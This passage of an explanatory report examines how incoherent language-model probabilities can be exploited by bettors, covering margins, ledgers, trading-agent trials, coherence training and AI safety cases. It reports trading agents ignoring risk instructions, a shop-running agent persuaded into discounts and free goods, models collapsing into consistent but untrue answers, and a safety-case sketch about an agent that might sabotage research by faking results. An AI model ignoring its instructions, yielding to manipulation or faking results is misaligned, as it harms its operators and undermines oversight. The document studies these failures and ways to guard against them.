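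A more incoherent model needs a larger margin. To cover the average guaranteed profit in Andrews and Sarkar's tests, GPT-OSS-120B would need a margin of about a quarter of a cent on a one-dollar ticket, and Mistral Small 3.2 would need about 20 cents. With a credence of 0.5, Mistral Small 3.2 could buy only at 30 cents or less and sell only at 70 cents or more. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues report that the gap between buying and selling prices in prediction markets is often 2 to 5 cents, equivalent to a margin of 1 to 2.5 cents.

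A margin also makes the system refuse some good deals. With a margin of 0.05 and an accurate credence of 0.60, it would turn down a ticket priced at 0.57. A margin of that size is still too small for larger conflicts. A model that prices A at 0.7 in one session and 0.3 in another would need a margin of 0.20.

Stake limits reduce a loss but don't prevent it. Zhang and colleagues also ran part of their trial on the prediction market Kalshi, where they gave each model 10,000 dollars and let it put at most 15 per cent of its account into any one market. But a Dutch book can use two markets. If a model with credences of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A bought 2,500 tickets on each, it would spend 1,500 dollars in one market and 1,250 in the other, both within the limit. It would collect 2,500 dollars whatever happened, and so lose 250.

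A limit on the total bet on any one event would keep this loss smaller. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) included one in Raven, a trading agent described in *Beyond Forecasting*, but such a limit works only if the software can identify which bets are related. In the Kalshi trial, one model lost 9 per cent of its account in a few hours when several related bets went against it at once. Limits also restrict good bets, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model should be able to bet heavily when it correctly estimates a 90 per cent chance of an event and the contract costs 60 cents.

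Software has to enforce the limits, whatever they are. Wang and colleagues report that the models in the Kalshi trial frequently ignored the risk advice in their instructions, and that only the hard-coded limits constrained them.

The rule aimed most directly at Dutch books is a ledger. It records, for each possible outcome, how much the system would gain or lose in total on all its unsettled deals, and rejects any deal that would leave every total below zero. Here is how it would treat a system with credences of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A:

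| Purchases | Total if A is true | Total if A is false | Ledger's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a ticket on A for 0.30 | +0.20 | −0.30 | Accept |
| The same, plus half a ticket on not-A for 0.25 | −0.05 | −0.05 | Reject |
| The same half-ticket on A, plus 0.4 of a ticket on not-A for 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.10 | Accept |

In the last row, a bettor gets around the rule by selling slightly less. The system can no longer gain and may lose 0.10, but the loss isn't certain. Requiring that the system have some possibility of gain would make little difference, because the bettor could sell it 0.39 of a ticket on not-A. The system would then gain 0.005 if A were true and lose 0.105 if A were false.

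A ledger can also stop a system from cutting its losses. Suppose the system pays 0.60 for a ticket on A, then gets evidence that lowers its credence in A to 0.02. It should accept an offer of 0.10 for the ticket, but the ledger would block the sale because it guarantees a loss of 0.50. The ledger would block the company's sensible purchase of insurance on Thursday for the same reason. An exception for new evidence would help only if the ledger could check that the evidence justified the change in price.

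Using the ledger also requires working out which outcomes are possible, which for complicated claims can be as hard as checking the probabilities for coherence. And the ledger can reveal conflicts only among the deals it records. If a model buys a ticket on A for 0.70 in one session and sells an identical ticket for 0.30 in another, separate ledgers would each show one harmless bet. A shared ledger would reveal the conflict, but the model would have to check it before every deal in every session, and confidentiality rules might prevent sessions from sharing records.

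### A bettor who knows more

A system with coherent probabilities can still lose heavily to a better-informed bettor, a limit of coherence that Bales also stressed. Suppose a system knows only that it rains on half of all days, so it sells tickets on "rain" and "no rain" at 0.50 each. Its prices are coherent and, over many days, calibrated. Each day, a bettor buys one ticket on whichever outcome a forecast predicts. The forecast is right 80 per cent of the time, whether it predicts rain or dry weather.

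The bettor pays 0.50 a day and collects 1 on four days out of five, for an average gain of 0.30 a day. This isn't a Dutch book, because the bettor loses 0.50 whenever the forecast is wrong. But over 100 days the expected profit is 30, and if the forecast's errors are independent, the chance that the bettor loses money overall is less than one in a billion. For comparison, a Dutch book against credences of 0.6 and 0.5 earns 0.05 per unit of gross stake.

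The ledger would allow all of these bets, and the system would need a margin of 0.30 to remove the bettor's average profit. It would do better to treat each order as evidence. If it knew that this bettor bought rain tickets only when a good forecast predicted rain, it would raise its credence in rain to 0.8 on receiving an order and charge 0.80. But it would have to know, or work out, what kind of bettor it was dealing with.

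### Losing to a predictor

A system can also lose to someone who can predict its choices. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) uses such a case to argue against causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by its effects.

A seller offers two boxes at 1 dollar each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put 3 dollars in each box she expected the buyer not to choose. Her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time, and the buyer knows all this. Whichever box the buyer chooses has a 25 per cent chance of containing the 3 dollars. The box is worth 0.75 dollars on average, so the buyer loses an average of 0.25 dollars by buying it.

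Causal decision theory nevertheless recommends buying a box. Choosing a box cannot change its contents, so the theory uses the buyer's credences about the contents before taking the choice itself into account. Let $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the buyer's credences that the seller predicted no purchase, the purchase of box 1, and the purchase of box 2. Box 1 contains money unless she predicted box 1, so the buyer's credence that it does is $p_0 + p_2$. For box 2, it is $p_0 + p_1$. The three credences sum to 1, so

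$$(p_0 + p_2) + (p_0 + p_1) = 1 + p_0 \ge 1$$

So at least one of the boxes has a probability of at least one half of containing $3. By this calculation, that box is worth at least $1.50, and the buyer expects to gain at least $0.50.

The buyer's credences can fit a single probability distribution. Someone equally likely to choose either box can assign a probability of 0.5 to box 1 containing money, and a probability of 0.25 to it containing money given that they choose it. A buyer who follows causal decision theory loses money on average because they use the first number to evaluate the purchase. Someone who follows evidential decision theory treats their choice as evidence about the prediction, so they use the second number and decline both boxes.

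A second version of the case makes the loss certain. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 0.20 dollars. The buyer knows that if the sale goes ahead, they will buy a box and lose 0.25 dollars on average, so they pay to cancel. They could have kept the 0.20 dollars by refusing both offers. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a Dutch book spread over time. The seller does not need to know more than the buyer, because someone else could make the prediction and fill the boxes without telling the seller what is inside.

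*Dutch-Booking CDT* outlines another method, in which the bettor offers one bet together with the choice and a second just after it. In the box example, a bettor could sell the buyer a ticket on "box 1 contains money" for 0.50 as part of the purchase of box 1. Right after the purchase, the buyer takes their own choice into account and values the ticket at 0.25, so the bettor can buy it back for that price. The buyer loses 0.25 on the ticket whatever the box contains, though a buyer who foresaw the second offer might refuse the first.

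The prediction does not have to be very accurate. If the seller is right 55 per cent of the time, she can put 2.10 dollars in a box instead of 3. The buyer values at least one box at 1.05 dollars or more, but the seller pays out an average of 0.945 dollars for each dollar she takes. Many people are predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61 per cent more often than it lost in about 2.2 million rounds.

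A computer program can be far more predictable, because anyone with a copy of a deterministic program can run it in advance. GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights are public, nearly always repeated its answers exactly in Andrews and Sarkar's tests.

A buyer could try to avoid the loss by tossing a coin that the seller cannot predict. The chosen box would then contain the money half the time, for an average gain of 0.50. But a buyer who follows causal decision theory never strictly prefers a coin toss to choosing a box, and a seller who could observe the toss might empty both boxes.

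Another proposal allows only choices that still look best once the buyer knows they have made them. None of the options passes this test. A buyer who has chosen either box would prefer the other, and one who has chosen neither would expect both to contain money. A buyer could instead follow on Tuesday the plan they would have made on Monday. This avoids paying the 0.20, but the buyer still loses on average if there is only one day and one decision.

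A buyer with imprecise credences who follows the maximin rule avoids the loss here. The buyer considers one probability distribution in which box 1 is probably empty and another in which box 2 is, judges each box by its worst case, and buys neither. The drawback, which Elga raised in his argument for exact credences, is that a person may refuse both of two opposite bets. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that causal decision theory needs either a substantial change of this kind or a replacement. But evidential decision theory leads to a sure loss in Conitzer's case of the two Beauties, so switching to it would not protect a system in every situation.

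### Trading agents

In trials in real markets, AI agents have mostly lost money, but much of the loss is due to inaccurate forecasts and badly chosen stakes. Zhang and colleagues had six models trade on Kalshi for 57 days from January 2026. All six lost money, with losses ranging from 16.0 per cent for GLM-4.7 to 30.8 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast.

Between 71 and 97 per cent of each model's settled bets were about the weather. The most accurate model won 53 per cent of its weather bets and the least accurate won 16 per cent. Models' win rates on these bets closely tracked their overall performance, so Zhang and colleagues identify wrong weather forecasts as the main cause of the losses. Their analysis does not measure conflicts between a model's forecasts, so incoherence might also explain some of them.

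Overconfidence can cause similar losses. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 questions from Kalshi. The average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 12 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 to almost 40 for GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to claims that come true 70 per cent of the time, and buys tickets on them at 0.80. It loses 0.10 per ticket on average, even if its probabilities are coherent, with 0.1 for each claim's negation.

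A forecaster that is right more often can still lose money, because profit also depends on price. A trader who pays 0.95 for tickets that each have a 90 per cent chance of paying 1 is usually right but loses an average of 0.05 per ticket. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which training for accuracy made trading results worse, and the most accurate agent lost 14.8 per cent.

Wang and colleagues separated the effect of betting rules from the effect of forecasts by calculating what different rules would have earned from forecasts their agent had already made on Polymarket. A forecast led to a possible trade when the agent's probability was higher than the market price.

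| Betting rule | Trades | Total stake | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dollars on every possible trade | 58 | $580 | −10.7% |
| The same trades, with more money where the agent disagreed more with the market | 58 | $580 | −55.5% |
| 10 dollars on each trade where the disagreement exceeded 5 percentage points | 48 | $480 | −9.3% |
| 10 dollars on each trade that passed Raven's risk checks | 42 | $420 | −4.7% |
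| Raven's risk checks and its own choice of stakes | 42 | $820 | +15.9% |

All five rules used the same forecasts, so the large differences in return came from which trades each rule selected and how much it staked. The worst rule put the most money on the largest disagreements with the market, where the agent was often confidently wrong. Raven's own rule starts from the Kelly criterion, under which the stake for a probability p and a price q is a fraction (p − q)/(1 − q) of the account. At a probability of 0.7 and a price of 0.6, that is a quarter of the account. Raven stakes only a quarter of the Kelly amount because its probabilities are uncertain.

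The forecasts were poor, with a Brier score of 0.329, which is worse than always answering 0.5. Raven's profit came from only 42 trades, some of them still unsettled, so it may have been luck. Researchers could use the same method to measure the cost of incoherence by keeping the betting rule fixed and replacing the forecasts with the nearest coherent ones.

Other trading experiments suggest that an agent's results depend heavily on how it trades. *When Agents Trade* (2025) found that in live markets for stocks and cryptocurrencies, the software directing an agent affected its results more than the underlying model did. In *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), an agent using the small model GPT-4.1 nano traded far more aggressively than a simple rule based on price movements. The agent lost heavily when its bets settled, while the rule made a profit.

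### An AI shopkeeper

Persuasion was a bigger problem when agents dealt directly with customers. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and the AI safety firm Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Employees talked the agent into many discounts and some free items, including a tungsten cube. When one employee pointed out that a 25 per cent employee discount made little sense because almost all the customers were employees, the agent announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online.

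The agent's steepest loss came from buying metal cubes and selling them for less than it had paid. Such trades guarantee a loss, but this mistake didn't require conflicting probabilities. The agent had quoted prices without doing any research. A ledger that included the cost of the cubes could have prevented the sales.

In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), newer Claude models ran the shop and could always see what they had paid for each item. Anthropic also instructed them to research prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. The shop became much more successful, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

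Employees kept looking for weaknesses. Some tried to buy gold bars below the market price. Another proposed fixing the January price of 400 pounds of onions at $0.65 a pound, the middle of the $0.50 to $0.80 range the agents had found. The shop would pay the difference if the price was higher and receive it if the price was lower. At $0.80 a pound, it would have owed $60. The draft terms of this bet included no margin for the risk, so someone who knew more about onion prices could have made money on average. The agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that US law bans such contracts.

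Persuasion can also create the inconsistencies that make a Dutch book possible. A customer could state a guess, as the user did in Andrews and Sarkar's experiment, to make a system's prices conflict, and then trade at those prices.

Anthropic also tried adding a second AI agent as the shopkeeper's manager. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects that many of the agents' problems came from training them to be helpful. The manager ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses, so it was a poor safeguard against persuasive customers.

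## Can models be trained or corrected to resist Dutch books?

Margins, stake limits and ledgers restrict what a system can do with conflicting probabilities but do not remove the conflicts. Developers can instead change the probabilities, either by correcting a model's answers before anyone uses them or by training the model to give different ones. Both methods can remove most of a bettor's guaranteed profit, but it is harder to do so without making the answers less accurate or less informative.

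### Moving to the nearest coherent probabilities

The easiest correction is to replace the stated probabilities with the nearest coherent set. This requires no training and no knowledge of which claims are true. The corrected probabilities allow no Dutch book on those claims, and by the accuracy theorem their total squared error is lower than that of the originals, whichever claims turn out to be true.

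Dragonevskiy tested such a correction on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, using 206 pairs of claims about real things. The correction raised accuracy from 52.7 to 61.2 per cent on pairs made up of a claim and its negation, but lowered it by 3.3 percentage points, from 50 per cent, on pairs that expressed the same claim in two ways.

The fall is compatible with the theorem because a count of correct answers ignores the difference between 0.51 and 0.99, which squared error takes into account. Suppose A is true, and the model gives it a probability of 0.6 in one wording and 0.3 in another. Only the 0.6 counts as correct, because it is above 0.5. The nearest coherent price is 0.45 in both wordings, so neither answer counts as correct after the correction. But the total squared error falls from 0.65 to 0.605, because the error for the second wording falls by more than the error for the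 first rises.

If the two answers in a pair disagree about whether a claim is likely, the correction makes both follow the more confident one. That helps only if the more confident answer is usually right. On the reworded claims, the model was right only half the time before the correction, so its confidence was probably a poor guide. The fall also amounts to fewer than 14 claims and could be due to chance.

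The theorem guarantees an improvement only in the total, so an individual forecast can get worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1 per cent of the vote at 0.40, and by at least 5 per cent at 0.50. The nearest coherent forecast is 0.45 for both. If the true probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, the correction brings the second forecast closer to the truth, and the total squared distance from the true probabilities falls from 0.04 to 0.025. But the first forecast was exactly right before the correction, so someone who asked only about the smaller margin gets a worse answer.

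Correcting each probability separately doesn't make a model's probabilities coherent. Language models often give probabilities too close to 0.5, so forecasters sometimes use a fixed formula to push every answer away from 0.5. The formula that Yuan and colleagues tested turns 0.6 into about 0.67 and leaves 0.5 unchanged. If a model gives a claim 0.6 and its negation 0.5, the formula therefore raises their sum from 1.10 to about 1.17. In their test, it increased the average squared conflict between claims and negations by 61 per cent. Matta and colleagues found that training on human feedback made models' confidence estimates more useful but did not restore coherence.

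### Correcting one question at a time

A system needs the whole list of claims to find the nearest coherent set, but users usually ask one question at a time. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built a forecaster that writes related questions itself. It asks a base model for a probability on each, then works out the prices at which a bettor would make the largest sure profit against those answers. It gives the bettor's price for the original question as its answer. For two wordings of one question, this price is the average of the two answers in log-odds.

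One round of correction isn't always enough. Suppose the base model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a rewording of it, and 0.7 to a rewording of the rewording. The corrected answers to the first two are about 0.55 and 0.65, which still conflict. Paleka and colleagues therefore applied the correction up to four times, with each new round starting from the previous round's answers. The table gives their results for GPT-4o mini on questions drawn from news articles. The bettor's profit is calculated for a market whose prices move as the bettor trades, so the figures are not comparable with profits per unit of gross stake. On this scale, prices of 0.5 for a claim and 0.6 for its negation give the bettor a profit of about 0.01.

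| Questions used for the correction | Profit on negations | Profit on rewordings | Average profit over ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negations, four rounds | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Rewordings, four rounds | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negations and rewordings, four rounds | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Conditional questions, four rounds | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

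The correction improved consistency on the relations it used, but it did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on the other relations. Correcting with negations made the average over all ten checks worse. For example, a model might give A and not-A probabilities of 0.5 each, "A and B" 0.4, and the negation of "A and B" 0.2. Making "A and B" agree with its own negation raises it to 0.6, which is higher than the 0.5 given to A. In the experiment, the share of "A and B" questions that failed their check rose from 20 to 65 per cent.

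The conditional questions did better. They ask how likely A is if B is true, how likely A is if B is false, and how likely B is, and the answers together imply a probability for A. These questions may have helped by raising new considerations about A, but Paleka and colleagues don't think the evidence is clear.

Using all ten relations would avoid favouring one of them, but one round takes 49 model calls per question, and r rounds take 49 to the power r. Paleka and colleagues estimated that with GPT-4o mini, one round would cost about 2 cents per question and four rounds about 2,500 dollars.

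Repairs of this kind can also cover preferences. Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper showed in *Dutch Books and Money Pumps* (2025) how a bettor can exploit language models' incoherent probabilities and how a trader can exploit their circular preferences. According to Andrews, they too reduced the problem by post-processing the models' outputs, which leaves the models unchanged.

### Training against a bettor

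Dragonevskiy changed the model itself, by making a bettor's profit part of what training tries to reduce. Each training step works as follows:

1. A program generates related claims whose logical relations it knows, such as a claim and its negation, or one claim in two formats.
2. The model quotes a price for each claim, which is the probability it gives to an affirmative answer.
3. The bettor chooses the bets with the largest guaranteed profit at those prices, using at most two claims at a time.
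4. The training program adds this profit to the model's loss, the number that training tries to lower, and adjusts the model's weights accordingly.

When there are only two claims, a formula gives the best bets. If a model prices a claim at p and its negation at q, the bettor's profit is |p + q − 1|/2. If it prices the same claim at p in one format and q in another, the profit is |p − q|/2. When the prices are 0.6 for A and 0.5 for not-A, training can reduce the profit by lowering either price.

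The trouble is that many pairs of prices give the bettor nothing. If A is true, 0.95 and 0.05 would be a good answer, but 0.5 and 0.5 or even 0.05 and 0.95 would satisfy the bettor equally well. Dragonevskiy's full loss therefore has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \cdot \text{profit} + \mu\,(p - t)^2$$

The task loss rewards correct answers to factual questions. The last part, the truth term, applies to the claims the bettor trades, where t is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The weights λ and μ set how much the profit and the truth term count. Claims about fictional things have no truth term, because an answer near 0.5 is reasonable for them.

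His first experiment left out the truth term. He trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model four times with the bettor and four times on facts alone. On new claims and their negations, the bettor's median profit was 0.003 against the models trained with the bettor and 0.331 against those trained on facts alone. But two of the four models trained with the bettor had collapsed, and did no better than chance on questions that required combining two comparisons, such as working out who is tallest from "X is taller than Y" and "Y is taller than Z". Models trained on facts alone answered 95 per cent of these correctly. One of the other two models trained with the bettor kept its accuracy, answering 97.5 per cent correctly, and the bettor's median profit against it was 0.006.

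### Coherent but useless

Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse. In one, the model gave every claim a probability of 0.5. In the other, it gave confident answers that were consistent with one another but no longer related to the truth. Collapse is the main risk of rewarding coherence alone, because a model can often learn to be consistent more easily than it can learn what is true.

A wider range of tests would catch the first kind. As Paleka and colleagues point out, a forecaster that always answers 0.5 passes checks on negations, rewordings and conditional questions. But if exactly one of three claims must be true, a bettor can sell the forecaster all three at 0.5 each, collect 1.50 and pay out only 1. No such test would catch a model whose beliefs were false but consistent, because its probabilities fit a distribution and so no list of claims allows a Dutch book. Only comparing its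 probabilities with the facts can reveal the error.

A similar collapse can occur when developers reward a model for giving the same answer each time they repeat a question. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) describes a test in which a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 64 multiple-choice questions with a single letter. Under these rewards, the model mostly settled on the same letter for every question. A bonus for exploring other answers could prevent this. But with one form of the bonus, a strength that prevented collapse in a fresh model was too weak to reverse it once it had happened.

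Letting the model quote intervals would give it another easy way to avoid exploitation, since an interval from 0 to 1 is always safe. Dragonevskiy proposes rewarding narrow intervals and having other bettors exploit those that are narrower than the evidence justifies, but he has not tested the idea.

### What the truth term and the bettor each contribute

Dragonevskiy's second experiment added the truth term and used ten training runs. He also trained ten models on facts alone and, in a later experiment, trained models with the truth term but no bettor. Profits are per unit of gross stake, on claims that the models had not seen in training:

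| Training | Median profit on a claim and its negation | Mean profit across two formats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Facts | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and truth term | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, truth term and bettor | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The models trained with all three parts answered 84.8 per cent of new factual questions correctly, compared with 83.2 per cent for those trained on facts alone. On the questions that combined two comparisons, they scored 91.4 per cent against 94.0, a difference well within the variation between runs. The models therefore became more coherent without clearly becoming less accurate.

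The truth term accounts for part of the result on negations. It pushes the probability of a true claim towards 1 and that of its negation towards 0, which already teaches the model that the two should sum to 1. By itself, it more than halved the profit, and adding the bettor then reduced the profit about eightyfold. Across formats, the truth term alone had no effect, so all of the improvement came from the bettor. Dragonevskiy's theorem about text prediction would lead us to expect this, since only the bettor compares the prices of one claim in two formats.

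It is less certain that the truth term prevented the collapses, because Dragonevskiy made two other changes at the same time. He lowered the weight on the bettor's profit from 1 to 0.3, and saved a copy of the model every 200 steps, keeping the one with the best combination of accuracy and coherence. The lower weight was probably not essential, because four runs with the original weight and the truth term averaged 95 per cent on the combined comparisons. But choosing among saved copies could have recovered a good model from runs that went wrong late in training. Even with these precautions, one of the ten runs clearly deteriorated, and another narrowly missed his standard for a stable result.

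Training on facts alone made the models less coherent, and a bettor's mean profit on sets of three linked comparisons rose from 0.0036 to 0.020. Training with a bettor reduced that profit to 0.0015, even though the bettor used in training never combined more than two claims. The improvement did not extend to every set of three related claims. In the first experiment, prices for A, B and "A and B" changed no more than would be expected by chance.

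### Other bettors, wordings and models

The bettor in these experiments was given the relations between claims, but in ordinary text it would have to identify them. Dragonevskiy therefore replaced the formula with a small neural network that divided its money among eight possible sets of bets. Four were genuine, and the other four could never guarantee a profit because they relied on false relations, such as treating "B is false" as the negation of an unrelated claim A. The network's only inputs were the prices and surface features, such as negating words and the number of words two claims shared. It learned to put 75 per cent of its money on the genuine bets, up from about 50 per cent.

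Training against this bettor worked as well as training against the formula on the main measures. The median profit on negations rounded to zero, the mean profit across formats was 0.041, and factual accuracy was 83.6 per cent. But accuracy on the combined comparisons was only 73.5 per cent and varied widely between runs. Dragonevskiy also has not tried finding related claims in open text, which is much harder than choosing among eight ready-made options.

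The method also worked on Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from a different family. Mean profit across formats fell from 0.125 to 0.061, and factual accuracy rose from 77.6 to 82.2 per cent. On negations, the median profit was almost zero but the mean was still 0.076, down from 0.221, so the training left large conflicts on a minority of claims.

Training also helped Phi-3.5-mini with a phrase it had not been trained on. Dragonevskiy trained the model on negations that began with the Russian for "it is not the case that", then tested it on "it is false that". The median profit was 0.0052 on the new wording, compared with 0.126 for models trained on facts alone. It was less than 0.00001 on the wording used in training, so some of the gain depended on the phrase. The other tests were easier because their new claims came from the same templates as the training claims.

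Results were less reliable on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The median profit on negations fell from 0.118 to zero, and the mean profit across formats fell from 0.059 to 0.030, just short of the halving that Dragonevskiy had required in advance. One of the four runs collapsed to 51.3 per cent factual accuracy, and another just missed his standard for stability. These runs reused the weights on profit and truth that had suited the smaller model. He later halved the weight on profit in two runs and raised the weight on truth from 0.5 to 0.8 in two others. All four stayed accurate. Two runs per setting are too few to establish that either is safe, but they suggest that the collapse came from the original settings rather than the size of the model.

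*LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that such training can achieve only so much, because the architecture of a system that works by predicting the next word guarantees that its probabilistic predictions will be incoherent. Even if this is right, it rules out only perfect coherence. A model might still meet a requirement that tolerates a small guaranteed profit for bettors, and a separate program could correct the model's answers before anyone bets on them.

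### Penalties that need no answers

Dragonevskiy's bettor looks for particular kinds of conflict, while Andrews proposes a penalty that would cover every conflict among the claims on a list. A program would build the claims from a fixed set of outcomes, ask the model for its probabilities, and use the guaranteed profit G(p) as the penalty. Calculating the penalty doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so training could use questions about the distant future. The penalty also changes smoothly as the probabilities change.

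Andrews suggests describing each problem in several ways, so that the model is also penalized when its answers to different wordings conflict. A second model could use earlier results to propose new problems likely to expose further conflicts. Andrews and Sarkar add that the penalty scores a whole set of answers exactly, so it might give a less noisy training signal than a learned reward model, which only estimates how good an answer is. They did not test this by training a model.

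A likely difficulty is that G(p) reflects only the worst conflict. If a model had a conflict worth 0.05 on one topic and another worth 0.04 on an unrelated topic, training to reduce G(p) would not target the smaller one until the larger had shrunk to 0.04. Training on many short lists would reduce this problem, as would adding up the profits from separate topics.

A more serious limit is that the penalty alone could not prevent collapses like those Dragonevskiy found. Andrews recommends using the penalty alongside other training signals.

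### Learning from outcomes and reasons

Training a model for accuracy only partly makes it coherent, even though any incoherent set of forecasts has a more accurate coherent alternative. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers rewarded it for accurate forecasts but not for coherence. On the ten checks by Paleka and colleagues, the training reduced a bettor's total profit by 15 per cent. The profit on "A and B" questions fell by three quarters, but the model became less consistent on negations.

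Yuan and colleagues trained a larger model for both accuracy and coherence. For each original question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related ones, including the negation, alternatives that together covered every possibility, and series of easier or harder thresholds. GPT-5.1, which could search the web, forecast every question separately and explained each forecast. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model then read all the forecasts and explanations in a group, which averaged about seven questions, and revised each probability. Its training penalized squared error on the original questions, conflicts within the group, and distance from GPT-5.1's forecasts, with about equal weight on each.

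They tested the method on 1,587 ForecastBench questions, all published after the Qwen model's release. The table shows changes relative to GPT-5.1's own forecasts, and negative numbers are improvements. The Brier score covers only the original questions.

| Method | Brier score | Conflicts among claims that should sum to 1 | Conflicts between thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
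| Training without the penalty for conflicts | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Training without GPT-5.1's reasons | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Training on ten forecasts of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest coherent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts coherent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

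Yuan and colleagues conclude that a system can become both more coherent and more accurate if it uses the reasons behind each forecast. Their comparisons support this, but also show that the two gains have different sources. Neither removing the penalty for conflicts nor replacing the related questions with repeated forecasts of the same question significantly changed accuracy. The accuracy seems to come mainly from learning how much to trust GPT-5.1's reasons. Without those reasons, the trained model was about as accurate as the simple correction to the nearest coherent forecasts.

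The last row of the table shows a milder version of the hazard that Dragonevskiy found. When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the forecasts and the relations between them, but not the reasons, it removed every conflict and became less accurate.

Their trained model was still exploitable. The typical amount by which the probabilities of a claim and its negation missed a sum of 1 fell from about 0.22 to 0.07, but the remaining gap would give a bettor about 0.04 per unit of gross stake. Moving the revised forecasts to the nearest coherent ones would remove these remaining conflicts and lower the total squared error within each group a little further, but it would not remove conflicts between questions in different groups. Yuan and colleagues say that cost and running time kept them from applying the method to large sets of related forecasts. The method also requires someone to identify the relations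 beforehand.

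## What would a safety case need to show?

Training and correction can shrink a bettor's guaranteed profit, but someone still has to decide whether a system whose probabilities still conflict is safe to use. In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, developers support that decision with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to the UK nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965.

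### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, show what such an argument might look like for advanced AI. They wrote it at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Their imaginary system is an AI agent that does research for an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. It works in an offline datacentre that the company resets after each run. The developer trains it through debates in which one AI system attacks another's answers and human judgement settles the outcome. The top claim is that the agent will not cause unacceptable harm, and it rests on four others:

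1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays the game well gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small while the company uses the agent.
4. Errors at that rate cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The developer must support each claim with evidence or further claims, and argue that this support is good enough. If the developer splits a claim into parts that do not logically add up to it, they must explain in a "side-claim" why nothing important is missing. A defeater is a specific reason why a step might fail. For example, trial debates about mathematics could provide evidence for the claim that human judges make few systematic errors, because researchers can check the answers. The defeater is that judges who do well in mathematics may do badly on questions that nobody can check. Buhl and colleagues leave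 a box in their diagram empty where they have no evidence, and conclude that current techniques cannot make the argument strong.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think AI safety cases use the name of the method but not enough of its substance. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and crash-free tests are only part of the argument for its safety. Too many AI developers, they say, start the safety case when the system is finished and argue that testers found nothing wrong. They want developers to start from hazards (potential sources of harm), remove or reduce each one, record the remaining risk, name the person who accepts it, and keep reviewing the case until the system is retired. Otherwise the case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise in approving a decision already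 made.

Some of this criticism doesn't apply to the debate sketch, since two of its four claims concern training. But they also fault an earlier sketch about cyberattacks for attaching evidence to a claim without an argument connecting the two, and that complaint applies to tests for Dutch books. "The guaranteed profit was 0.002 in our tests, so the system is safe" would also lack a connecting argument.

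### A top claim with no blanks

No published safety case seems to have unexploitable probabilities as its top claim. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with its argument for a system that estimates the probability of harm. Their nonprofit, LawZero, calls that argument a formal safety case in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), but its top claim concerns hidden goals. The case below is therefore assembled from parts. It starts from Dragonevskiy's definition of "understanding", which specifies a class of bettors, a limit on their guaranteed profit and the ways of asking a question that the deployer treats as equivalent.

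Imagine an insurer that lets an AI system buy and sell contracts on rainfall at 50 sites. For each site and day, rainfall falls into one of four ranges, which combine into 14 claims that are neither certain nor impossible. Those 14 claims form one list. The insurer might fill in the top claim like this:

| Part of the claim | Example | Problem if the insurer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| System | Version 3, with fixed weights, instructions and quoting software | The insurer could test one version and use another |
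| Claims | The 14 rainfall claims for each of 50 sites and each day | A new claim could conflict with the tested ones |
| Bettors | Anyone who can combine any claims on a list but does not yet know the rainfall | Someone who has already seen the rain gauge can win with a single bet |
| Wordings and sessions | Any wording that the insurer's reviewers judge equivalent, in up to 100 sessions between updates of the weather data | A bettor could buy in one session and sell in another |
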